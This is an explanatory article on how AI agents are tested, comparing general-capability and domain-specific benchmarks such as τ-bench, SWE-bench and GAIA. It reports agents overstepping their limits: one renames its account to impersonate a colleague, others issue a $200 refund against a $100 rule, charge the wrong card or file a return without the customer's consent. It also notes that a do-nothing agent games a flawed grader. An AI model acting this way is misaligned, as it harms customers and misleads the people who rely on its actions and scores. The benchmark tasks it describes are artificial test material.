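# General-capability and domain-specific tests of AI agents, and what falls between them

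## Agents, test environments and scores

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal through several steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. An airline's chatbot might only answer a question about baggage allowances, while an agent working for the airline can look up a passenger's reservation, cancel it and book another. Researchers and companies test agents and use the scores to compare models, track progress and decide what to deploy.

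Tests of AI agents fall into two broad kinds. General-capability tests cover many sorts of task, and people treat the scores as evidence of what an agent can do in general. Domain-specific tests stay within one line of work, such as airline customer service or software repair, and apply the rules of that work. Buyers usually have one particular job to fill and a published score for something else, so it matters how well one kind of score predicts the other.

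### The parts of an agent test

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model cannot open a file or cancel a ticket. The software around it, called the scaffold, makes such actions possible. The scaffold assembles the text the model receives at each step, carries out the model's tool calls, returns the results, keeps whatever memory the agent has, and stops the run. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as the model and scaffold together. Many authors call the scaffold the "agent harness", which is easily confused with the evaluation harness, the separate software that runs agents through a test and collects the results.

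The environment is whatever the agent acts on during the test, such as websites, files, databases, applications or sometimes a simulated person. The agent and environment exchange actions and observations through an interface, which may be a web browser, a command line or a fixed list of tool calls. *Ready For General Agents?*, an ICLR Blogposts essay on testing general-purpose agents, calls this interface a protocol. The interface limits which agents can take the test, since an agent made only for conversation cannot click a button on a web page.

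*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides terms for the remaining parts. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. The grader decides whether the attempt succeeded, and can be a program, another language model or a person. Programs are fast and repeatable, but they tend to reject valid solutions that nobody foresaw. Language models work better for open-ended tasks, but their grades vary and need to be checked against human ones. Human graders remain the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

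### One booking, from request to score

The following example is an invented task for an airline's customer-service agent, modeled on τ-bench (tau-bench), a widely used test that the customer-service company Sierra released in 2024. The test-maker prepares a small database of passengers, flights and reservations, a policy document, and four tools for looking up reservations, searching for flights, cancelling and booking. A second language model plays the customer from a script. In the script, Ana booked a basic-economy seat from Lisbon to Berlin nine hours ago. Her flight is next Tuesday, but she now wants to fly on Thursday instead. Under the policy, nobody can change a basic-economy ticket, but any passenger can cancel within 24 hours of booking and get a refund.

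Ana writes that she needs to move her Berlin flight to Thursday. The agent, whose instructions include the policy, asks for her reservation number and calls the lookup tool. The environment returns the fare class, flight and time of booking. The agent has to work out from the fare class that the flight can't be changed, and from the time of booking that it can still be cancelled for free. It searches Thursday's flights, finds a seat, explains that it will have to cancel and rebook, and waits until Ana agrees. The cancel call marks the old reservation as cancelled in the database, and the booking call adds a new one. The agent tells Ana that she now flies on Thursday, and the conversation ends.

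The grader, here a short program, then compares the database as the agent left it with a copy the test-maker prepared in advance. In that copy, Ana's Tuesday reservation is cancelled, she has a Thursday reservation, and every other record is unchanged. The attempt scores 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The evaluation harness then restores the database and starts the next task. An agent that passes 40 of 50 such tasks has a success rate of 80%.

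An exact comparison of this kind costs little to run and is hard to sway with persuasive wording, but it fails any good resolution that the test-maker did not think of. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Such mismatches may be common. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench and asked them afterwards whether the agent had succeeded. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that had failed the automatic check to be successes, and 33% of those that had passed it to be failures or only partial successes. They were not necessarily right in each case, since a customer can mistake a polite confirmation for a completed booking, but the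 automatic check and the customers' ratings clearly measure different things.

### What changes when the system acts

A test of a model's answers needs only a question, a response and a way to mark the response. On such a test, a model could earn full marks for correctly describing the cancel-and-rebook route without changing any reservation. A test of an agent gives no credit for the description. Anthropic's guide uses the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

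Because actions change the environment, their order matters too. Suppose the agent cancels Ana's Tuesday seat before checking whether Thursday has any room. If Thursday is full, she has no flight, and someone else may already have taken the Tuesday seat. A test-maker can undo the cancellation by resetting the database, but an airline often cannot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back.

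Errors also carry forward. If Ana has two reservations and the agent looks up the wrong one, every later step can be sensible and still wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair mistakes would complete a 20-step task about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it would complete the task about 36% of the time. Real agents do repair mistakes, so these figures are too low. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

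Errors that go unrepaired often occur early in a run. In the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. The median run lasted 27 steps. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed silently at step 2. The agent took the empty output for success, built a website in the wrong place, and met its first error message at step 23. The models in that study date from 2025, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Wang and colleagues also found that errors began early. They used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of teams of agents, and the typical fault came 18% of the way through the run. A grader that checks only the final state records the failure but not where it began, so researchers keep the trajectory.

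### Whose score it is

The scaffold affects every step an agent takes, so a leaderboard score depends on both the scaffold and the model, although readers tend to credit it to the model. One airline's scaffold might block a cancellation until the agent has confirmed a replacement seat, while another's might truncate the policy to save space. The same model would then handle Ana's request differently at the two airlines.

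Changing the scaffold can have a large effect on a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test made of real software-repair problems. The model solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models in the standard scaffold. These are leaderboard entries, so the runs may also have differed in other ways. The study by Zhao and colleagues was better controlled, because it ran seven models in each of three scaffolds on the same tasks. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of tasks in one scaffold and 40% in another.

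In an extreme case, the model contributes almost nothing to the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) audited a data-collection test on which two leading models had both scored 97.5 out of 100. A fixed script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold did the hard parts: retrying failed requests, paging through the results, removing duplicates and submitting the answer. The grader checked the form of the submission but not its contents against the true records. After the auditors left those decisions to the model and graded the contents, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1.

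*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 22 benchmarks to show that agent scores rank fixed pairs of model and scaffold more reliably than they rank models alone. Its reliability coefficient has the form S / (S + N), where S is the variance in scores from lasting differences between the things being ranked, and N is the variance from test conditions that could reorder them. A value near 1 means that the ranking would probably hold under a new set of conditions. The coefficient ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for the fixed pairs and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. Much of the gap arises because a model may happen to work well with one scaffold, which is a real advantage for someone buying the pair but distorts a ranking of models. Adding tasks barely reduces this distortion, because every new task runs through the same few scaffolds. A researcher can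 instead put all models in one scaffold, which gives a fair comparison, but only for that scaffold.

### General-capability and domain-specific tests

A general-capability test is one whose score people use to support claims beyond any one line of work. GAIA is an example. Its questions are conceptually simple for a person, but an agent has to combine web browsing, reasoning, tool use and the handling of images or other files to answer them. Answering these questions is not itself a job, so the score is of interest as a measure of those combined abilities.

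In a domain-specific test, the tasks, rules and grading all come from one line of work. Ana's booking, for example, would fit into the airline part of τ-bench. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes tests of this family as ones where the domain determines the tools, the database and the policy, and the tasks test whether the agent behaves as that policy requires. An agent could excel at finding obscure facts on the web and still give Ana a change that her fare does not allow.

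The labels "general-capability" and "domain-specific" describe tests and the claims people base on them, not agents. A general-purpose agent can take an airline test, and a coding agent can take GAIA if GAIA's protocol allows it. The same score can be used for either kind of claim. A developer who cites a software-repair result to show that a model is good at agentic work in general is making a general claim from a domain test, and needs further evidence that performance on software repair carries over to other agentic work. Published taxonomies draw the boundary between general and domain-specific tests in different places.

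### Capability, reliability and applicability

If an agent has handled Ana's request correctly once, we know it is capable of the task, but not whether it would do the same tomorrow or for a customer who explains herself badly. Anthropic describes the shift from testing capability to testing reliability as a change in the question a test answers, from "Can we do this at all?" to "Can we still do this reliably?"

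In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe four aspects of reliability, which they take from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. A consistent agent handles Ana's request the same way on each run. A robust agent still copes when she asks to "swap" her flight, or when the database returns dates in another format. A predictable agent states lower confidence in the cases where it is likely to fail. An agent is safe, in their narrow sense, if a failure leaves her with her old booking and does not cancel somebody else's. They argue that a highly capable agent can still be unreliable, and that a weaker one can be dependable within its limits.

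Two agents with the same 80% success rate can differ in how useful they are to an airline. If one fails the same ten tasks out of 50 on every run, and all ten involve group bookings, the airline can send group bookings to its staff. If the other fails a different ten on each run, the airline has to check everything. Distinguishing between them requires repeated runs and measures such as pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

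Applicability is whether a result holds for a particular job and setting, which an agent's capability and reliability on a test don't establish. Zhou and colleagues measured this directly by testing the same agent on the same 165 tasks with human and simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most general-purpose simulated customers, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, volunteering details early, staying polite and seldom pushing back. The people were paid to role-play, and a traveller with a real flight to catch might be even harder to serve.

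An agent's score can depend as much on the channel as on the customer. In March 2026 Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* moved the same sort of customer-service task to simulated phone calls. Voice agents from three providers completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio, and 26–38% once Sierra added accents, background noise, poor connections and interruptions. Text agents that reason before replying completed about 85%. Part of the gap between voice and text exists because the voice agents ran on different models, but that does not explain the drop from clean to realistic audio. By Sierra's account, leading models now routinely score above 80% on the text versions of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, but an airline could not assume a similar rate from an agent answering its phones.

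## How published taxonomies divide agent tests

The split between general and domain-specific tests is older than agents built on language models. In *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2017), José Hernández-Orallo described it as a contrast between ability-oriented and task-oriented measurement. More recent surveys of agent tests use other categories and differ on which tests they count as general.

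### Tasks and abilities

Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014), an earlier version of the article, matches each kind of test to a kind of system. A system built for one job, such as a chess program, calls for a task-oriented test, whose score supports a claim only about how well the system does that job. Such a test may even measure the engineers more than the system. On this view, the team behind Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess with the help of a powerful computer. Systems such as household assistants need ability-oriented tests, because their owners will give them jobs that no tester listed. Scores on these tests would support claims about tasks that are new to the system.

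Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. The ability is necessary for those tasks but may not be sufficient. Driving, for instance, requires spatial ability and many other things. Testers can't observe an ability directly, so they have to argue that the exercises they chose require it. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

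Both kinds of measurement can use the same arithmetic. Let M be a set of tasks, p(μ) the weight of task μ, and E[R(π, μ)] the expected result of system π on that task. The system's average performance is then

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every task μ in M.

M and p have to represent one job in a task-oriented test and an ability, such as planning, in an ability-oriented test. An airline could take M from its customers' requests and p from how often they make them. A tester of planning has no record of every task that requires it or how often each occurs, and so has to choose M and p on theoretical grounds. The difference between the two kinds of test is also a matter of degree, because merging two classes of task gives a more general class. Hernández-Orallo arranges the classes in a hierarchy, with specific tasks at the bottom and general intelligence at the top.

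But merging tasks does not guarantee that a high score reflects an ability. A robot could recognise whether it is facing a chess board or a bridge table and start the matching program. Hernández-Orallo calls this the "big-switch approach". In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe used this approach in a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged 96 on a dozen IQ tests, close to the human average. They wrote it for types of question they had already seen, and said that it was not intelligent.

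Ability-oriented measurement was at an early stage when Hernández-Orallo described it, and it still lacks an agreed list of abilities. His later chapter for the OECD, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, proposes fourteen. *Just aware enough* (2026) restates the distinction and the original reason for measuring abilities, arguing that such evidence is relevant to how a system will behave outside controlled conditions or when things go wrong.

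### Four recent schemes

In their survey, Yehudai and colleagues sort agent tests by what a developer wants to assess. Tests of core capabilities examine planning, tool use, self-reflection or memory. Application-specific tests examine a known type of product, and the survey covers web, software-engineering, scientific and conversational agents. Generalist tests are for agents meant to handle many kinds of work. A further category, developer frameworks, contains software rather than tests. With LangSmith, for example, a company can monitor an agent during development and grade it on the company's own scenarios.

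*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies evaluations by what property of the agent they assess and how they assess it. The properties are behaviour as the user sees it (including task completion, speed and cost), capabilities, reliability, and safety. The "how" covers the mode of interaction, the data, the way of computing the metrics, the tooling and the setting. Neither "general" nor "domain-specific" is a main category. The scheme treats domain as a feature of the data, since an evaluator can pick a dataset from software engineering, healthcare or finance. The authors work at the business-software company SAP, and their scheme suits a buyer who already knows what job the agent will do and wants a checklist of what to verify. They note that a company may have to write private test cases from its own policies to test compliance.

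*Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent tests by what the agent acts on and what it must be able to do. It lists six environments (coding, web, operating systems, mobile devices, science and games) and five capabilities (planning, self-reflection, interaction, memory and "general"). The scheme is meant to help researchers choose a test for an agent they have built. Every agent test has an environment and also demands some capabilities, but the survey usually discusses a test under only one of the eleven headings. Not every environment is a line of work. Zhu and colleagues observe that tests set in games are mostly meant to measure general capabilities such as planning and reasoning, since few people need an agent to play games.

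The essay from ICLR Blogposts defines five levels of how freely a researcher can run any agent in any environment. Each level adds one freedom to those below it.

| Level | What it adds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agentic skills | Comparison of models on written prompts, with no environment | BFCL, GSM8K, HotPotQA |
| 2. Domain agents | An environment that responds to the agent's actions | τ-bench, AppWorld, WebArena, Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench |
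| 3. Cross-model harness | Several environments under one evaluation harness | HAL |
| 4. Protocol-centric | Different agents in the same environments, if they all use one protocol | BrowserGym, Harbor |
| 5. General agent evaluation | Freedom for each agent to use its own protocol | None when the essay appeared |

The essay's comparison table lists these freedoms in five yes-or-no columns: comparison across models, interaction with an environment, several environments, several agents, and independence from any one protocol. Level 1 has a single "yes", and each higher level keeps the earlier ones and adds another. The step from level 1 to level 2 changes what the agent has to do, while the later steps change only the software that runs the tests. A high level therefore doesn't mean that a test is hard or broad. HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, brings together nine existing level-2 tests,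 so the same airline task could be at level 2 or level 3 unchanged.

Level 4 still constrains the agents. Harbor, for instance, connects them to every environment through a command line, so an agent designed to reach its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, cannot work as intended. Yehudai and colleagues count Harbor and another framework, Exgentic, as first steps towards testing one agent everywhere.

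### Where six tests fall

The table below places six well-known tests in the four schemes. τ-bench, SWE-bench and GAIA are described above. BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model makes the right tool calls. OSWorld consists of tasks on a desktop computer, and OpenAI's GDPval consists of work assignments from many occupations.

| Test | Yehudai and colleagues | Mohammadi and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | ICLR Blogposts |
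|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Core capability: tool use | Process: data and leaderboards | Capability: interaction with tools | Level 1 |
| τ-bench | Application: conversational agents | Objective: reliability | Capability: interaction with people | Level 2 |
| SWE-bench | Application: software engineering | Objective: task completion | Environment: coding | Level 2 |
| GAIA | Generalist | Not placed | Capability: general | Not placed |
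| OSWorld | Generalist | Not placed | Environment: operating systems | Not placed |
| GDPval | Not placed | Not placed | Not placed | Not placed |

τ-bench changes category most, although nobody disputes what it contains. Yehudai and colleagues go by the product it tests, a conversational agent. Mohammadi and colleagues go by its best-known metric, pass^k, which measures consistency over repeated attempts. Zhu and colleagues go by the simulated customer on the other side of the conversation. An airline that wanted a customer-service test would find it quickly in the first of these surveys. In Mohammadi and colleagues' scheme it would have to know already that consistency was what it wanted to measure.

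Taxonomies disagree about whether OSWorld is a general test. Its 369 tasks include office work, everyday chores, professional software and workflows that cross several applications. Zhu and colleagues treat the desktop as one environment among others, which makes OSWorld a test of desktop agents. It is a general test if the desktop is seen as a place where people do many kinds of work. The taxonomies disagree in the same way about AppWorld, which simulates a set of everyday apps. Yehudai and colleagues class it as a generalist test, while the ICLR essay classes it as a domain-agent test.

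A test's level can also change between versions. The original BFCL fits level 1 because it consisted of fairly simple, one-step requests. According to Yehudai and colleagues, the second and third versions added multi-turn conversations and required the model to track a changing state. These additions make them look more like level 2.

SWE-bench's original tasks have stayed the same, but the way models attempt them has changed. In the original set-up, the researchers put the relevant code into the prompt and the model wrote its repair as text. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Zhu and colleagues describe models used this way as closer to "semi-agents". Later scaffolds gave the model a terminal to search and edit files. A SWE-bench score from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore come from different kinds of system.

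Both surveys that classify GAIA treat it as general, but they describe its environment differently. Zhu and colleagues call the test offline, while Yehudai and colleagues call its environment dynamic. Each description has a basis, since GAIA is a fixed set of 466 questions but an agent may have to browse a changing web to answer them.

GDPval appeared in September 2025, after the surveys by Mohammadi and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. The two later schemes do not classify it either, and none of the four has an obvious category for it.

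### Four meanings of "general"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "general", which has at least four meanings in the literature on agent tests. A high score supports a different conclusion under each meaning.

BFCL is general in the sense that it tests **a component skill that agents use everywhere**. An agent that cannot fill in a tool call correctly will struggle in an airline, a hospital or a code repository. A low score is more informative than a high one, because the skill is necessary but not sufficient. A model that often gets its calls wrong will probably fail at a rebooking like Ana's, but one that writes flawless calls may still make them in the wrong order. ICLR Blogposts describes the same limit for level 1, where a model can show a skill in principle but not that it can use the skill reliably in a long task.

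Even the claim that a test measures a particular skill can be too broad. Hernández-Orallo notes that competitions for planning software don't test whether a system can tell when a problem calls for planning, because the researchers have already decided that it does. Tool-use tests can have the same gap if every request needs a tool. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore list a separate metric, invocation accuracy, for how accurately an agent decides whether to call a tool.

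GAIA is general in the sense that a single task requires many skills. Yehudai and colleagues treat this design as one of two ways to test generalist agents. A correct answer is evidence that the agent can combine web browsing, reasoning and other skills on tasks of that kind, which separate tests of each skill cannot show. Failure is harder to interpret because a weakness in any one of those skills may have caused it.

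**A pool of tasks from many domains.** The other route Yehudai and colleagues describe is to pool existing tests. AgentBench, for example, spans eight environments, including operating systems, databases and games. A pooled score supports a claim about average performance over the domains in the pool, and that average depends on how the domains are weighted. Suppose agent A completes 90% of software tasks and 50% of clerical tasks, while agent B completes 60% and 70%. With equal weights, A leads by 70% to 65%. If clerical work makes up four-fifths of the pool, B leads by 68% to 58%. Anyone extending the claim to another domain has to argue that it resembles those in the pool.

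The big-switch objection also applies to pools. According to ICLR Blogposts, each environment in HAL has its own fixed agent set-up, and researchers swap the model inside it. This is a reasonable way to compare models. But a model that does well on all nine tests has done so as part of several different agents, so the results do not show that any one of those agents is general.

ICLR Blogposts reserves the term "general agent" for a system that can enter an unfamiliar environment, learn how it works, and do the tasks there without anyone re-engineering the system. A good result on a test of this ability would be evidence that an agent will cope with a buyer's own systems after little custom work, which is what buyers of general-purpose agents most want to know. This meaning is also the closest to Hernández-Orallo's idea of ability-oriented measurement.

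The General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, before language-model agents, suggests a limit to that inference. Programs received the rules of each game only when play was about to start, so they could not prepare for a particular game and had to adapt to succeed. Yet Hernández-Orallo judged that many of the programs that played well would fail in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of video games, and that good players of those games would do just as badly in the competition. The competition programs could adapt to new rules only if the rules were written in the usual language. Likewise, an agent test of this kind would support claims about new environments only if they differed from the old ones in ways that the test had covered.

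These meanings are easy to confuse. A company might cite its agent's GAIA score as evidence that customers can install the agent anywhere, but the score measures how well the agent combines skills, not how well it adapts to new environments. The claim may be true, but to support it the company would have to test the same agent in several unfamiliar environments and report the results.

### Breadth and specificity

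A test can become broader without becoming less specific, contrary to what a simple split between general and domain-specific tests implies. GDPval, for example, covers many occupations, but each of its tasks belongs to one of them. A lawyer's task in GDPval can depend on professional knowledge as much as an airline booking depends on fare rules.

Breadth and specificity are better treated as separate axes. Breadth is the range of activities a test covers, and specificity is how far each task depends on the knowledge, tools and rules of one line of work. SWE-bench and GDPval are both specific, but SWE-bench is narrow and GDPval is broad. GAIA is broad but not specific, because its questions belong to no particular occupation. The original BFCL is narrow, because it tests only tool use, and it is not specific either. Zhu and colleagues separate general-purpose tool tests such as BFCL from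 specialised ones such as ComplexFuncBench, in which the agent must use booking services and respect a user's constraints. ComplexFuncBench therefore ties tool use more closely to one kind of work.

The five levels in the ICLR essay instead describe the range of agents that can take a test. Hernández-Orallo had already drawn a diagram with one axis for the range of abilities tested and another for the range of systems the test can accommodate, with testing becoming harder along both. A test can therefore cover a broad range of tasks but still exclude most agents because of its protocol.

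Some tests do not fit the split because they measure a property that matters in every line of work. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 283 tests of language models using a version of the two-way split plus a third group, "target-specific", which holds agent tests along with tests of safety, robustness and other risks. It divides the agent tests in a similar way, into tests of single capabilities, of several capabilities together, of proficiency in a domain, and of safety and risk. For example, a test of whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in a web page measures neither general capability nor skill at a job. Similarly, the pass^k score on τ-bench's airline tasks measures reliability in one domain, but a buyer in any domain might ask for the same measurement.

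The two-way split remains useful if it classifies the claims that scores support rather than whole tests. GDPval's overall score supports a general claim in the pooled sense. Its results for lawyers alone support a claim about legal work, or at least about the legal assignments in the set. An employer who needs the narrower claim can use those results, but they rest on fewer tasks. If an agent completes 80% of 1,200 randomly sampled tasks, 30 from each of 40 occupations, the standard error of its overall score is about 1.2 percentage points. For a single occupation with the same success rate, it is about 7.3 points, so two agents ten points apart on that occupation's tasks could easily be equally good at the job.

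## How domain-specific tests work and what their scores show

In software repair tests, success is usually judged by checks that the project's own developers wrote. In customer service tests, it is judged by whether a company's records end up as the company's rules require. Researchers have closely examined the best-known family of each kind, SWE-bench and τ-bench with their successors, and found many faults.

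### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of open-source software. Someone reports a fault as an "issue", and a developer later submits a patch, a set of code changes that resolves it. Patches often come with new tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the patch, but not the tests.

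One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, Django's login function should not query the database when there is no username. The agent searches the repository (the project's collection of files) for that function and finds that it looks up a user in every case. The agent adds a line that ends the function early if the username or password is missing, and may run its own checks before it stops. The evaluation harness then applies the agent's patch and runs the hidden tests.

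According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every task has tests that fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Each task also has regression tests, which pass both before and after the developers' fix and check whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent's patch has to pass all of these tests, so a patch that solves the login problem but breaks password resets would score 0. A patch can score 1 even if it looks nothing like the developers' own, because the grader runs the code and does not compare the text.

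The original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects (*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026). Some had vague instructions or tests that rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each. In August 2024 it released 500 of those tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard leaderboard for coding agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. The solutions often span several files, and each task has a human-written specification that supplements the original issue.

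### A customer, a policy and a database

Ana's airline booking followed the general design of τ-bench. A retail task from Sierra's original test shows the grading in more detail. The simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. In her script, if she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is also described as in debt, sad and very brief.

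The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order. The agent has to look up the order, work out that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell Mei both figures, and get her agreement before filing the return. The score is

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". If either factor is 0, the attempt fails. Sierra's researchers acknowledge that a pass may not be enough to show success, since an agent that files the return without Mei's explicit consent breaks the policy but still scores 1.

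An exact comparison works only if each task has a single right outcome, so the designers rewrote the customers' scripts until they could find no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to look for tasks with suspiciously low success rates. Requiring a single outcome also excludes requests that a competent employee could settle in several ways.

The tools enforce some of the rules. An agent that tries to charge a payment method missing from the customer's profile gets an error message. Other rules appear only in the policy document. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags, so an agent that enters the wrong number gets no error message.

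In the original test, customers could only talk. In τ²-bench, which Sierra released in June 2025, a telecom customer also has a simulated phone, with 30 tools for reading and changing its settings. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records and can, for instance, enable roaming on a line. Only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to work out that airplane mode might be the problem, ask the customer to check, and interpret the answer.

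Sierra built these tasks from small faults, each with three pieces of code. In the airplane mode fault, one piece turns airplane mode on at the start, another specifies the repair, and a third checks whether the phone has service at the end. A program combined the faults into 2,285 tasks, and Sierra took a balanced sample of 114. The program also confirmed that the listed repairs solve each task and that the task remains unsolved until the last repair is made. The telecom grader runs only the final checks, so the agent can pass with any actions that get the phone working.

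The design also lets researchers test diagnosis separately from guiding a customer, by giving the agent the customer's tools and rerunning the task without a customer. In 2025, models' success fell by around 20% when they had to work through the customer. The simulated telecom customers had an error rate of 16%, with critical errors at 6%, compared with 40% and 12% for the earlier retail customers. A failure on a retail task may therefore well have been caused by the simulated customer rather than the agent.

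On τ-bench, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of the telecom tasks in 2025. Leading models now complete more than 80% of the tasks in each of the three domains.

### The rules of a bank

In the airline tasks, the agent receives the whole policy with its instructions, but few regulated businesses could fit their rules into a document that short. Sierra's τ-Banking, part of the 2026 release of τ³-Bench, simulates customer support at a financial-technology company whose rules fill 698 documents, or about 195,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The documents cover 21 product categories, including business accounts, credit cards and buy-now-pay-later plans. They contain both information a customer would see, such as interest rates and fees, and internal procedures for verifying identity,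 handling disputes, replacing cards and making offers to customers who want to leave.

A task requires information from 18.6 documents on average. The agent has to search for the relevant ones, work out how they apply to the case, and then make several tool calls. It can therefore fail in a way that isn't possible in the airline tasks, by reasoning correctly from the documents it found but missing the one that changes the answer.

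Only a test-maker who knows a domain's procedures can write a grader for them. If a customer reports a card payment she does not recognise, for example, someone who works at the bank would want to know whether the agent verified her identity, followed the dispute procedure and replaced the card in the prescribed way. An outsider who does not know these steps might be impressed by an agent that apologises and refunds her at once.

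τ-Banking covers support work in a regulated industry, not the judgement of a licensed professional. A good score would not be evidence that an agent can give investment advice, much less diagnose a patient or draft a contract. In 2024 Sierra's researchers named medicine, tax and law as more advanced domains, with more complex data and rules, for later agents. They had chosen retail and airlines partly because they could write plausible policies for them from common sense.

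### What carries over to another employer

Domain tests can catch expensive mistakes in conversations that look normal. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists several from τ-bench's airline tasks. One agent refunded $200 for a delay, although its instructions set the amount at $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. A third bought a ticket with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment.

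A high score on the airline tasks is evidence that an agent can follow the test's policy with the tools and simulated customers provided, but it does not establish that the agent will follow a different airline's policy. Sierra deliberately simplified its rules, and the restriction that stopped Mei from making both a return and an exchange is there partly to make the tasks easier to design. A real shop might allow both, set deadlines that vary by product, or let staff make exceptions for good customers. An agent's ability to use discretion is especially hard to infer from tasks that each have one correct outcome.

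Software scores have the same limit, so a company with private code, unusual tools and its own conventions cannot assume that an agent will do as well on its code as on popular open-source projects. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta builds tests from its own code changes. A language-model agent selects past changes, turns them into a candidate test, and runs the test on models whose relative strength Meta already knows. If the candidate fails certain quality checks, the agent diagnoses the problem and revises the test, with people reviewing at set points. Meta built tests this way for five groups of its developers.

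The checks need no human label for each task, and they rejected a deliberately trivial test and five broken graders. When the researchers shuffled the models' labels so that there was no true order to find, at most 1.4% of simulated tests passed. Shahidi and colleagues regard the checks as necessary but not sufficient. The checks are also somewhat circular, because they judge a test partly by models' known strength. If a model that is weaker elsewhere really were better at Meta's code, a good test might look faulty.

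### How tasks and graders go wrong

A score supports a claim about an agent's ability only if the test has both task validity and outcome validity. A task is valid if an agent can solve it when, and only when, it has the ability being tested. An outcome is valid if the grader correctly determines whether the agent solved the task. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), the UIUC Kang Lab audit that uses these terms, found that such failures can make an agent's measured performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

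*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. When the policy requires a refusal, the correct final database is the same as the initial one, so an agent that never acts passes. The do-nothing agent has no understanding of ticketing rules, yet its score is higher than the 35% GPT-4o got in 2024. The paper proposes a checklist to help test-makers prevent such errors.

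Many of the answer keys were wrong as well. The leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect keys, contradictions of the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon AGI checked the airline tasks by hand in 2025, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares their findings with another manual check and with the judgements of two language models. The paper distinguishes keys that depend on database results the agent never receives from keys that conflict with the written policy. A key of the second kind might require the agent to refuse a refund that the policy allows.

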